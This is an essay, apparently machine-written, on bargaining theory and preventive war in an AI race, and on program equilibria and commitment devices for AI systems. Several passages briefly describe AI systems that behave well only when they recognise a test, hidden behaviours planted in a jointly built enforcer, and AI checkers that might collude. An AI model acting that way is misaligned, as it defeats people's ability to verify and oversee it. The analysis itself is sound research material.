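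Fast AI progress is dangerous on this account because it could make a decline that might have taken decades happen in months. There would be less time to make concessions, and each would have to be larger.

### The visibility of a lead

Power shifts often result from choices, such as a decision to invest in a new weapon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if rivals can see such a decision perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the investment.

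The same thing happens to West and East if East's rise is optional. Suppose West's chance of winning stays at 0.8 unless East starts a weapons programme, and the two split each prize 80–20. East gets 40 over the two periods. If East openly starts the programme, West attacks and East gets only 25, so East doesn't start it.

A secret programme is more tempting, because East gets 20 today and 85 later if West doesn't notice. West knows this, so it may attack on suspicion. If war does damage worth 15 to each side, attacking is West's best choice once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 23 percent. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that states may strike without conclusive evidence.

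A greater shared interest does help here. If each side would lose 30 from war, West needs to be about 38 percent sure before it attacks. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, discusses Debs and Monteiro's model in relation to the 2003 Iraq War and also counts the losses from war as a factor. It emphasises the delay between investing in weapons and gaining strength from them, which gives the other side time to attack.

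Rivals can see a large data centre while it is still being built, which gives them time to object or attack. But they may not see a better AI training method that runs on chips already in place, so they might have only suspicion to go on.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views, in separate chapters, on whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. The West–East example supports Kreps on openness but gives no reason to want speed, since a fast, visible shift made West attack in the first example.

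### What a first-strike advantage adds

A first-strike advantage can ruin a settlement even when the balance of power isn't shifting. In the earlier surprise-attack game, which had a single prize of 100, surprise added 0.1 to the attacker's chance of winning, so West could expect 55 from striking first and East could expect 35. West's share in a settlement that neither would break then ranges from 55 to 65, instead of 45 to 75. If surprise adds 0.2, they can expect 65 and 45, which total 110, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

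Powell treats the advantage of a surprise attack as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. If surprise adds 0.2 to the attacker's probability of winning, West's probability falls from 0.8 if it attacks first to 0.4 if it waits and East attacks. The problem goes beyond reciprocal fear, because however the two sides divide what they are disputing, at least one would attack even if it were certain that the other would not.

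Greater losses from war help with this problem. If each side loses 30 in a war, settlements from 50 to 70 become possible again, even when surprise adds 0.2 to the attacker's chance of winning. But a first-strike advantage makes a coming decline more dangerous. In the two-period example, an extra 0.1 from surprise raises the value of attacking today by 20, because the attack decides both prizes. With losses of 30 each and an equal split of the later gains, West was indifferent between war and peace before surprise was added. With surprise, it gets 150 from attacking and 130 from peace.

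### Would a race to superintelligence invite an attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to proposals that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps by undermining its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but point out that a rival that shared them would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyber operations or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the attack limited.

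They consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race.
- It might hide its progress. That would be hard, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But that requires a very close race, which leaves no time for the extra safety work that a comfortable lead is supposed to allow.

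Better security doesn't solve the problem either. It can protect the lead by stopping rivals from stealing the research and keeping up, but then they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also observe that a gradual lead would give rivals plenty of warning, and so time to intervene. This is compatible with the finding that slow shifts are easier to settle. A slow lead gives rivals more opportunities to attack. It also gives them less reason to use any one of those opportunities, but only if the leader makes concessions along the way.

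The argument depends on AI being able to shift power as much as the racers expect. Fearon doubts that it can, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere. Rapid economic growth wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that the danger of a decisive advantage isn't great enough to justify a preemptive attack.

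If Fearon is right, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 greatly exaggerates what AI could do to a nuclear power. But Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes greater resilience as a remedy. A country that expects to survive a period in second place has less to fear from a rival's lead.

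Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think such a war would be more likely if a country were trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The two-period example suggests a reason. West attacks because it is strong today and expects to lose that strength. If its chance of winning today were only 0.5, it would value war at 85, and East could prevent war by conceding all of today's prize, even if West's chance later fell to zero. A country that is already behind expects less from war, so it is easier to satisfy, at least when the later prize is no bigger than the present one.

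The United States once considered fighting to keep its lead over the Soviet Union. In 1953, before the Soviets had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that if deterring them indefinitely became too great a burden, the country might have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. It never started one, so a shrinking lead doesn't make war inevitable.

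Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different problem, which can arise without a shift in power. If two patient states spend 20 percent of their combined resources on arms every year, and war would permanently destroy only 15 percent, at least one of them would do better to fight and then disarm. An expensive AI arms race could create the same incentive. Peace is the better option when war would be very destructive, which supports the shared-interest argument.

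### Signalling restraint

The rising side could try to convince its rival that it will not abuse its future power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this as a game between a leader in AI, such as the United States, and a rival that may attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The leader knows whether it is "restrained" or "aggressive", but the rival doesn't. An aggressive leader would gain from using its advantage to destroy the rival's sovereignty, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

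The leader first sends a signal. The rival sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. The signal is a loss to the leader, and the rival's response depends on when the leader has to bear it.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
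| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the refund is large enough |

Sunk costs often work as signals because only a sincere party would bear them. They fail here because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to prevent an early attack. It will accept any cost that a restrained leader would accept, wait until it has the advantage, and then use it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

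A promise backed by a penalty can work because the penalty changes what the leader will want to do later. In the basic model, the rival can believe the promise if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from breaking it. Both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so neither incurs the penalty, and the rival never learns, or needs to learn, which kind it faces.

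The signal can distinguish the two kinds only under two stranger conditions. An aggressive leader would have to prefer an immediate war to holding an advantage it couldn't use, for example because it feared the rival would catch up. The penalty would also have to exceed the leader's gain by at least the cost of that war.

The main difficulty is making the penalty large enough. In the original two-period example, West will keep the peace only if it gets 45 later, and East could get away with giving 15, so a penalty of 30 is enough to make East's promise credible. But if AI makes the later prize worth 300 instead of 100, West needs 205, East could get away with giving 75, and the penalty has to be 130. Patell and Guest warn that sums that seem enormous today might look trivial to a country made far richer by powerful AI. Such a country might also care little about its reputation, and its voters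 might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

The leader's intentions may change too. Suppose a rival would lose 15 from a preventive war and 150 if the leader destroyed its sovereignty. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is at most 15/150, or 10 percent. If the rival would lose 30 from the war, the limit rises to 20 percent. If the loss from destroyed sovereignty also doubles, to 300, the limit returns to 10 percent.

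The rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain about the danger. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it. If it puts the chance of the first at 50 percent, the second at 50 percent given the first, and the third at 30 percent given both, it sees a 7.5 percent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. In the example, that is low enough for the rival not to attack, even without a perfect guarantee. Patell and Guest consider restraint much more practical under doubts like these than when the rival is sure of all three.

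Signals can also backfire. New oversight rules for secret AI weapons might reassure a rival, but they might also lead it to think that such weapons are nearly ready.

*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that takes limited steps to contain a rising one without going to war. Because the declining state is already protecting itself, the rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. In that model, preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. West and East are in that position because they want the same prize, so their problem isn't just mistaken suspicion.

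### Whether higher stakes bring an early settlement

Supporters of the shared-interest argument can reply, as *Freeing Thucydides* does, that higher stakes give rivals who foresee all this a strong reason to settle early. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a race is so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. A country would then hold back if it saw even a 12 percent chance that its rival would too, since the threshold is about 11 percent. That threshold depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If a country valued racing alone at 9, the threshold would be 50 percent, and if it valued it above 10, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

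An early settlement between West and East must do more than divide today's prize, because West would still prefer war even if East offered all of it. Suppose East also agrees to limit its rise, so that West's later chance of winning is 0.65 rather than 0.3. Even if East takes all the later gains, peace gives West 150 and East 50, compared with 145 and 25 from war, so both sides do better when East limits its rise.

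The reply is right that greater losses from war strengthen this incentive. If each side loses 30 in a war, East's gain from the agreement rises from 25 to 55, while its gain from secretly breaking the limit stays at 35.

Higher stakes can also mean that the later prize is worth more, which makes agreement harder. If that prize is worth 300 and East takes all the later gains, West will accept peace only if its later chance of winning stays above about 0.73. East must then give up more of its rise, however much both sides dread war. Anyone who argues that AI raises the stakes therefore has to say whether it mostly increases what war would destroy or what the winner would get.

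The shared dangers from AI itself that Root considers may also make a limit easier to accept. East might then slow down partly for its own safety, even if West did not threaten war.

Some of the things rivals bargain over are themselves sources of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, and giving one up leads to further demands. Powell reports Fearon's result that this need not cause war if each concession shifts power only slightly, because the weaker side concedes a little at a time and never finds it worthwhile to fight. A concession that shifts power suddenly can cause war. An agreement to share advanced chips or access to a powerful model might therefore be safer if carried out in many small steps rather than in one transfer.

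A limit on East's rise has to stay in force after West can no longer impose it. West also has to detect any breach while its chance of winning a war is still high enough for its threat to matter.

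## Check what the AI systems can commit to and verify

Governments can sign a treaty that limits East's rise, but they can't show a rival the reasoning that will later decide whether they keep it. AI systems might be able to, because another party can read their code, run it or help to write it. Researchers have designed several ways for rival systems to use this to make binding commitments.

The surprise-attack game is a good test when striking first adds 0.2 to the attacker's chance of winning, because that version is a prisoner's dilemma.

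| | East holds back | East strikes |
|---|---|---|
| West holds back | 60, 40 | 25, 45 |
| West strikes | 65, 5 | 45, 25 |

### Programs that hold back only against their own copy

Suppose each side submits a program to make its choice, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for an equilibrium among such programs. In the simplest example, both sides submit a program that holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own and strikes otherwise.

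If both sides submit this program, both hold back. West can't gain by switching programs, because East's program would then strike and West would get at most 45 instead of 60. If East switched, it would get at most 25 instead of 40. So the two sides can keep the peace even in a game played only once, where neither trust nor talk would have helped.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can enforce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For West and East those minimums are 45 and 25. If the programs can also choose how to divide the prize, they can enforce any division in the bargaining range, from 45 to 75 for West. This solves the commitment problem, but the two sides must still agree on which division to write into their programs.

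The copy-checking program is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that slightly different versions written by different communities will defect against each other. One extra space in East's code would start the war. The two sides could agree on the exact text beforehand, but this becomes difficult once the programs do more than play one simple game. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that systems with different jobs may need very different code.

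### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed programs that reason about what a rival will do instead of comparing text. Each program tries to prove from the rival's code that the rival will hold back. If it succeeds, it holds back too. Otherwise, it strikes. An extra space in the rival's code no longer matters, because it doesn't change what the rival does.

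Two such programs can both reach a proof even though each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The statement here is "both programs hold back". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. The system can check this reasoning from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and hold back.

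Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld explains that a version of the argument still works if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limits are high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

The program's default action matters a great deal. Suppose engineers write a more lenient program, which holds back unless it can prove that the rival will strike. Two such programs will strike each other, even though each holds back by default. The argument from Löb's theorem also works with the two actions swapped, so each program proves that the other will strike.

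Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when a lenient program meets the strict one, the lenient program holds back and the strict one strikes. In their proof, swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions. The lenient and strict programs are mirror images, and the strict program never holds back against an attacker, so it must be the one that strikes. If West's program were the lenient one, West would get 25 and East 45. A state that required proof of an attack before striking could therefore do worse than one that required proof of restraint before holding back.

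Cooper and colleagues' main doubt about this approach is that proving anything about the output of a rival's program may be difficult or impossible if the program is a large neural network. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs, and Oesterheld agrees, but Filan doesn't know whether the argument still holds for beliefs that haven't been proved.

### Programs that simulate each other

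A program can also find out what its rival will do by running it. If both programs simply do this, neither ever finishes, because West's runs East's, which runs West's, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by having each program occasionally cooperate without looking. With the probability set at 1 percent, the program works like this:

1. West's program draws a random number. One time in a hundred, it holds back at once.
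2. Otherwise it runs East's program, with West's own code as the input, and copies whatever East's program does.
3. The simulated copy of East's program follows the same rule. It either holds back at once or runs another copy of West's program.
4. Eventually one of the copies holds back without looking. The program that was running it does the same, and so on all the way out, until the original program holds back.

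The chain is certain to end, after an average of 99 simulations. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program also limits the damage an aggressor can do. If East submits a program that always strikes, West's program strikes back 99 percent of the time. East then averages 25.2, far less than the 40 it would get from peace, and West averages 44.8.

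For a large AI model, 99 simulations might take too long in a crisis. If the program cooperates without looking 20 percent of the time, the average falls to 4 simulations. East would still get only 29 by always striking, but it would catch West off guard one time in five.

The simulating program only has to run its rival, so it can handle a neural network that nobody understands. According to Oesterheld, it also cooperates with the strict proof-seeking program, so the two sides wouldn't have to choose the same method.

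A third nuclear power makes simulation much harder. Each program would then have to run two others, each of which would run two more, so the number of simulations would tend to grow without end. Simulating one rival picked at random doesn't always work either. If East strikes in a simulation run by West's program, the simulation may not show whether East started the conflict or was punishing the third power.

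Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines the number of layers of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so the simulations eventually stop. These programs can support any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can.

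Simulating a rival's system also requires a working copy of it. If East handed one over, West could run it through thousands of invented crises to learn when East would back down. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure for problems like this, with each side revealing its secrets only if the other does too.

Clifton and colleagues give an example in which one side has two secrets, its military strength and the details of a new weapon. It reveals both on condition that the rival never uses what it learns about the weapon and that the two sides settle the dispute by a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. A general who has learned about the weapon can't forget it, so the first condition is easier to enforce if a sealed program does the inspecting and both sides then delete the program.

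### Systems that think alike

Two systems might also cooperate because they are similar. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself, perhaps one trained in the same way on similar data. If the agent cooperates, its near-copy probably will too, and the agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose West's system puts the probability that East's system will make the same choice at r. On this reasoning, holding back is worth 60r + 25(1 − r) to West and striking is worth 45r + 65(1 − r). Holding back is better if r is above 8/11, or about 73 percent, and East's threshold is the same.

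Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is a good reason to hold back. It is a good reason under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence of. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, West should strike however similar the systems are, because West's choice doesn't cause East's. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that this debate gives engineers little guidance on how to build a system that reasons in either way.

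*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) largely avoids this dispute by giving each program a single number that measures how much the two programs differ. Each program holds back only if that number is small. If a state changes its program to make it strike, the number rises, and the rival's program can then strike too. Tennenholtz's copy-checking program is the extreme case, which holds back only if the two programs are identical.

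This depends on whether the measurement detects the differences that matter. West and East might build systems that agree on almost everything, then each retrain its own to behave differently in a crisis. A general measure of similarity could easily miss that change.

### Merging into one system

The two systems could also replace themselves with a single successor. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between companies. Companies that trade with each other have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the people who run the merged company have interests of their own. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they control to it.

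Dai argues that a new system built jointly by the two rivals would also be easier to verify. They would only need to check it while building it, which seems much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. Clifton and colleagues call a closely related idea a "value handshake".

Merging can also create value. If the disputed territory contains a mine worth more to West and a port worth more to East, a joint system can use each where it does the most good by both sides' standards.

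However, the two sides would have to agree on the weights. Weights equal to their chances of winning a war, 0.6 for West and 0.4 for East, are the obvious choice but don't guarantee a 60–40 split. If each side values every unit of the prize equally, a unit adds 0.6 to the weighted average when it goes to West and only 0.4 when it goes to East. The successor would therefore give West all 100 units, and East would rather fight. The weights produce a 60–40 split only if each extra unit matters less to a side than the last, for example if each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its share. Alternatively, the two sides could draw lots to decide whose goals the successor will pursue, with a 60 percent chance for West.

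The weights also mean little until the two sides agree on how to measure their goals. If East's system doubled every number in its statement of what it values, its weight of 0.4 would have the effect of 0.8, and the successor would give everything to East. Each side would therefore have to prove what it values as well as what it can do. Even then, they would have to bargain over the odds of the lottery, because many different odds would be better for both sides than war.

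Dai also suggests that systems could stay separate but modify themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. As more systems joined, only two blocs might eventually remain, with nobody outside them to act as the third party. Two great powers could have this problem from the start.

### A jointly built enforcer

A joint system could also have the narrower goal of acting according to a treaty, like the successor Clifton and colleagues describe. The treaty version of the shared-interest argument relies on a similar enforcer.

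In the two-period example, a penalty of 30 was enough to make East's promise credible. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 60. With a later prize of 300, catching only half raises the required penalty from 130 to 260. But East would keep only 225 of that prize by breaking its promise, so even the threat of confiscating all 225 wouldn't deter it. For that threat to work, the enforcer would have to catch at least 58 percent of breaches.

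It would also have to be able to impose the penalty after East had grown strong. That means controlling weapons, or something else that East can't do without, and each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system. Building the system together would help, because each side could inspect the code and training data from the beginning. But either side might still plant a hidden behaviour that the other's inspectors would miss.

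States that don't trust a common enforcer could take turns giving up their dangerous options. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this as a game-theoretic form of disarmament, in which each side verifies the other's last step before taking its own. AI systems might do this by taking turns committing to lines of code that rule out certain actions. The steps must be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping partway. Some games have no such sequence, and finding out whether one exists can take an impractical amount of computation.

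### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All of these devices fail if East can show West one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so in the surprise-attack game both sides would strike.

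Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose West secretly replaces its peaceful program with one that strikes, and East detects the change with probability d. If East detects it, both strike and West gets 45. If not, West gets 65. Keeping the peaceful program gives West 60, so West does better to keep it if 45d + 65(1 − d) is below 60, which happens when d is above 25 percent. If striking first adds 0.3 to the attacker's chance of winning instead of 0.2, East has to detect the change more than half the time.

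When both sides have a greater shared interest in peace, less inspection is needed. If striking first adds 0.3 but each side would lose 30 from war instead of 15, a successful surprise attack is worth only 60 to West, the same as peace. West then gains nothing by cheating, even if East can't inspect anything. Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma also suggest that partial openness helps. The more information was available to programs about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain, and the more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues also see a danger in this, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead.

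Testing a rival's system is easier than reading its code, but the system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters cheating only if the system can't tell tests from the real situation. When it can't, testing can work well. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an agent that can't tell whether it is in the real world or in a simulation its opponent is running to decide whether to trust it. The agent has a reason to behave well in both cases, since its behaviour in the simulation could determine how the opponent treats it in reality. A rival would find it very hard to test how a military system behaves in a nuclear crisis, because the test would need to imitate satellite feeds, radio traffic and the behaviour of the system's own commanders.

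Even a complete copy of the code would not prove which program was running in East's command centres. West would need either inspectors there or chips that kept a tamper-proof record of what they ran. If it relied on the chips, it would have to trust their manufacturer.

Human control creates another difficulty, because a leader who can overrule a system's decision to attack can also overrule its promise not to. There are good reasons to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do, but that involvement means West could verify every line of East's code and still not know what East's leader would do. These devices would bind a state only if its leader gave up the power to override them or rivals found another way to hold the leader to the system's promise.

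Recent research has begun replacing short, readable programs with language models. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret programs approximately, which is more practical but relies on judgement instead of proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs that could read one another's code, and the models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. An approximate interpreter might miss a deception that a proof would rule out.

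Making systems more open also takes time, which rivals in a close race may not have.

### Commitment races

A better ability to commit can itself cause a war, because two systems can bind themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose West's system commits to demanding 70 of the 100 and East's commits to demanding 50. They fight, and West ends up with 45 and East with 25. West would have kept 50 by accepting East's demand, and East would have kept 30 by accepting West's.

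Both can have good reason to do this. If West expects East to accept 30 with probability p, demanding 70 is worth 70p + 45(1 − p) and giving way is worth 50, so demanding 70 is better if p is above 20 percent. For East, demanding 50 is better than settling for 30 if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that West will give way. If both estimates are above 20 percent, both systems will commit and go to war.

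If each side would lose 30 from war, both thresholds rise to 50 percent. A shared interest in peace makes each side more cautious, but two systems can still go to war if each is confident that the other will back down.

Being able to read each other's code doesn't necessarily prevent conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with an example about scheduling a meeting. In the West–East version, West could submit a flexible program that demands 70 unless East's program always demands 50, in which case it accepts 50. If East expects this, its best choice is a program that always demands 50. But if West expects a similarly flexible program from East, West's best choice is a program that always demands 70. If both hold these expectations, each submits an inflexible program, and they fight even though each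 program can read the other perfectly.

The side that commits first, and visibly, can leave the other to choose between giving way and war. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it has finished studying its rival, which makes it more likely that the two will commit to incompatible demands.

The demands could also come from honest disagreement about fairness. East may think an equal split is fair and insist on 50. West may think the shares should match the disputed territory's population, which is 70 percent Western. If a system always accepted its rival's idea of fairness, rivals would have a reason to invent self-serving ones, but two systems that refused to compromise would end up fighting.

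Clifton and colleagues mention a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Each agent sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but not often enough to make it profitable. If East accepts West's demand of 70 just under 20 percent of the time and otherwise fights, West averages slightly less than the 50 that East considers fair. West then gains nothing by inventing a self-serving standard. If West asked for only 55, East could accept almost half the time, so a small disagreement would be less dangerous than a large one. But a demand of 70 would still lead to war about 80 percent of the time, or about 50 percent if each side would lose 30 from war.

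### Safe Pareto improvements

If West and East can't agree on a division, they might still agree on a less destructive fallback. For example, they could promise that if both hold firm, they will draw lots for the whole prize instead of fighting, with a 60 percent chance for West. As before, the draw is worth 60 to West and 40 to East.

But holding firm then no longer risks war, so both sides will always do it and the lottery will decide every dispute. If West expected East to back down, it was counting on 70, and if East expected West to back down, it was counting on 50. Each might therefore reject the lottery, even though they can't both be right.

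Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a more careful solution in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which begins with two countries that both want to annex an oil-rich desert. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that no player can end up worse off than in the original game, however the original would have been played. The usual method is to improve the outcomes while keeping the game's strategic pattern the same. The players then have no reason to choose differently, and they don't need to agree on what would have happened in the original game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends this approach to someone who chooses which game others will play and can't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

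*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each, but if both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each.

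Instead of acting, the countries write their choices on paper, reveal them together, and carry out the outcome they agreed in advance for that combination. If one country chooses "navy" and the other chooses an announcement, the first still gets 5, but the second now gets 2 instead of 0. If both choose announcements, each gets 3.2, and if both choose navies, the damage is smaller than before. The extra value comes from outcomes that neither country would have chosen by itself, such as a public random draw that gives one of them control of the entire seaway.

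The countries' leaders can play this game themselves, and anyone can see afterwards whether they kept their promises. For states that insist on human control, it is therefore more suitable than methods that require a rival to inspect an AI system's reasoning. The countries still need a reason to keep their promises, such as their reputations or an outside authority.

Safe improvements don't always exist. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works out when they do, and its results rule one out for the original West–East game of compromising or holding firm. Three of the game's four outcomes divide the full 100, so neither side can gain in any of them unless the other loses. A change that keeps those three outcomes and the strategic pattern the same must also leave the war outcome unchanged. Letting West and East pay each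 other doesn't make a safe improvement possible.

West and East can avoid war by bringing in an outside investor. They promise that if both hold firm, they will divide the prize 60 to 40 instead of fighting, and each will pay the investor the 15 it would have lost in the war. This leaves them with 45 and 25, the same as if they had fought, so neither has a reason to play differently. They sell the investor the right to these payments before the game begins. If the investor expects both to hold firm in four cases out of nine, as in the earlier equilibrium, the right is worth 30 × 4/9, or 13⅓. West and East split that equally, which raises their average payoffs from 53⅓ and 33⅓ to 60 and 40.

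This result is elegant but hard to apply to a world war. Someone would have to be able to collect a debt from two great powers. The investor must also have no influence over those powers, because it makes money when both hold firm and so has a reason to encourage hostility.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default choice. When two programs meet, they work out what their defaults would lead to. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the original West–East game, those payoffs are 50 for West and 30 for East, so after a clash between demands of 70 and 50, the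 two sides could be sure of 50 and 30 instead of the 45 and 25 they would get from war.

That is only 5 more for each side, and it leaves another 20 that the method can't assign to either. If West and East could divide the prize in any way, neither side would be guaranteed anything, because a division can give one side nothing without wasting any of the prize. The result also assumes each side is certain that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

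There may also be several safe improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between the players made safe improvements more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. West and East could argue in the same way over the investor's 13⅓. If they failed to agree, they would be back in the original game, with the same risk of war.

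## Test the prediction on existing models

Game theory describes how rational players behave, and a language model may not be rational. It might miss the better of two equilibria, or escalate because a prompt reads like Cold War fiction. Researchers can test this by having models play the games. If the shared-interest argument is right, models should hold back when war would hurt both sides, and do so more reliably as the harm increases. Most experiments so far have tested something slightly different, so how far each result bears on the argument depends largely on what the experiment rewarded.

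### A war game with two moves

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet in a simple war game. In each period, two copies of the same model choose at the same time between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks, or after ten periods if neither does. The models don't know about the ten-period limit. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each player without assigning them numbers. From best to worst, they are attacking while the other does nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

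Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version added a third player, another told the models there would be exactly ten periods, and another let them post public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known last period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
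| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

On average, adding a third player made war more likely, as theory would suggest. In just over half of the three-player wars, all three attacked at once. The basic game ended in war 65 percent of the time on average, but GPT-5 almost always ended up at war with its copy, while Sonnet never did.

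These results are weak evidence about the shared-interest argument, because the prompt ranks outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes that a great war would be a disaster even for the side that started it, so joint restraint would rank first. Chupilkin set out to study a security dilemma, in which each side's fear of attack gives it a reason to attack first, so a high war rate is unsurprising. Swapping the top two outcomes in the ranking would produce a stag hunt, which is much closer to the argument.

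The 100 percent war rate with a known last period also needs careful interpretation. Gemini reasoned backwards from the tenth period and concluded that attacking at once was the only rational strategy. That would be correct in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here an attack ends the game, so the attacker gives up whatever later periods would have brought.

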